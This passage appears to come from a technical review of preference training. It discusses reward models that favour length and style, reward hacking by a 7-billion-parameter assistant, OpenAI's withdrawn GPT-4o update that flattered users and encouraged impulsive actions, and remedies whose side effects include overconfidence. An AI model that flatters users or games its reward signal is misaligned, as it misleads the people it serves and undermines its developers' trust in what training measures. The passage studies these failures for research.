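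R1's stage-by-stage results are harder to interpret. The AlpacaEval scores were adjusted for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the large gain in the last stage. The Arena-Hard gain may partly reflect a better fit to the kind of judge Arena-Hard uses, since DeepSeek-V3 had judged R1's preference pairs with Arena-Hard's prompt format.

### Smaller reward models give more weight to style

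While developing Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter assistant with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard score with style control. With the smallest, the score depended much more on whether style control was on, and the reward rose during training as answers got longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

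The team gives exact scores for several runs, but the runs with the largest reward model trained a different and much stronger assistant:

| Reward model | Training method | Arena-Hard | With style control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL penalty | 46.6 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, averaging within answers | 48.7 | 46.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, averaging within answers, limited rewards | 50.8 | 45.8 | 5.0 |
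| 72 billion | KL penalty, averaging within answers, limited rewards | 90.0 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| 72 billion | None of these techniques | 91.0 | 89.4 | 1.7 |

The differences are smaller with the large reward model, though scores near 90 also leave less room for a gap. The three runs with the small reward model are easier to compare because they used the same assistant. Before style control, the run with limited rewards scored highest, 2.1 points above the run without limits. With style control, it scored 0.8 points below that run, so style probably accounts for the whole gain.

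The choice of reward model also affected accuracy. The assistant scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025 with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the smallest one, while coding scores differed by less than 1%.

Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, did little to predict these problems. The smallest reward model scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that above about 90, a model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more than a slightly higher score.

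### When GPT-4o began to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased flattery.

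Changing the relative weights of two rewards can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If these rewards are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.05, but with equal weights the flattering answer leads by the same amount. OpenAI did not publish its weights or test each change separately after the failure, so its explanation remains an early assessment.

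The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward, so training a model to earn approval could make it both flatter people and do well in the trials.

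OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case shows a preference signal failing in a widely used product. OpenAI was adjusting a mixture of rewards and did not compare training orders, so the case does not test whether preference training should come before or after reasoning training. Training on verifiable rewards afterwards might not have fixed the problem. When Blank and colleagues wrongly told an OLMo 3 assistant that its answers were mistaken, it gave in about as often after such training as before.

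### Better style can come with better accuracy

People have good reasons to care about style, since a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow and a short answer saves time. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people largely agreed with how the reward models scored lists, so removing all credit for structure would make the reward a worse match for what readers want.

Preference data also contains a signal about accuracy. *JudgeProfile* found that the more correct answer was preferred more than half the time in all 17 datasets tested. A reward model can therefore learn to favour correct answers, along with whatever style preferences the data contains.

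Nemotron-Cascade shows that accuracy and style can improve together. During preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model with two modes gained in mathematics and code. It also improved from 63.5% to 66.8% on GPQA Diamond and from 74.4% to 77.8% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the broader improvement in reasoning to less repetition and wordiness, so better style seems to have helped accuracy here.

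Preference training raised accuracy on both benchmarks, but only the GPQA gain lasted. After the next stage, which trained instruction following, the GPQA score was still 66.1%, while the MMLU-Pro score was back to 74.5%.

### How well the remedies work

One simple remedy is to match the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, as DeepSeek did for R1. But this doesn't stop the reward model from favoring confident or flattering answers, and DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with a reward model trained on unmatched pairs.

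Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs to counter a specific bias. They exaggerated a feature such as jargon in an answer and labelled the altered version as worse. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so the reward models kept their general ability to judge answers.

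A judge can also reason before it decides. In *Judging the Judges*, this lowered measured style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for one judge and from 0.68 to 0.49 for a Claude model. It was the most consistent remedy in those tests, but most of the bias remained.

These results concern judges, and a less biased judge doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

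$$\tilde R=R_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

One experiment tested a penalty meant to shorten the assistant's answers, with its weight $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs of 600 steps at each value. The penalty did shorten the answers, but it also made the assistant overconfident and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so preference training alone did not cause the damage; the penalty did.

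Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so developers who checked only answer length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the remedy a success. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift from one bias to another. Once longer answers no longer score higher, training more strongly reinforces other features that raise the score, such as confident wording. Expressions of doubt also add length, so a length penalty may remove them directly.

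The penalties in this experiment were severe. With $\lambda=4$, an answer that is 100 tokens longer must score 4 points higher before the penalty to end up with the same reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would have to prefer the longer answer about 98% of the time. A gentler penalty might do less harm. Nemotron 3 Nano's developers reported no loss of accuracy from their much smaller length adjustments.

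Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a remedy that works from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of each answer is known. The difference appears only in the new answers an assistant writes after training on the altered reward. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it worked. They recommend testing a remedy on at least two assistants and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

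*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on harder pairs, taken from real votes in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. These pairs can reveal a bias that ordinary pairs don't, but the set is fixed, so it cannot show what an assistant will learn.

A correctness gate, like the one in Nemotron-Cascade's instruction stage, gives stronger protection where a program can check the answer, because style cannot make up for a failed check. With that gate, IFEval scores rose by at least 25 points, while Arena-Hard scores fell by less than 4. But a gate does not protect against errors that the program doesn't check for. A summary can pass a word-limit check and still contain a false claim, and stating that claim more confidently could earn a higher preference score.
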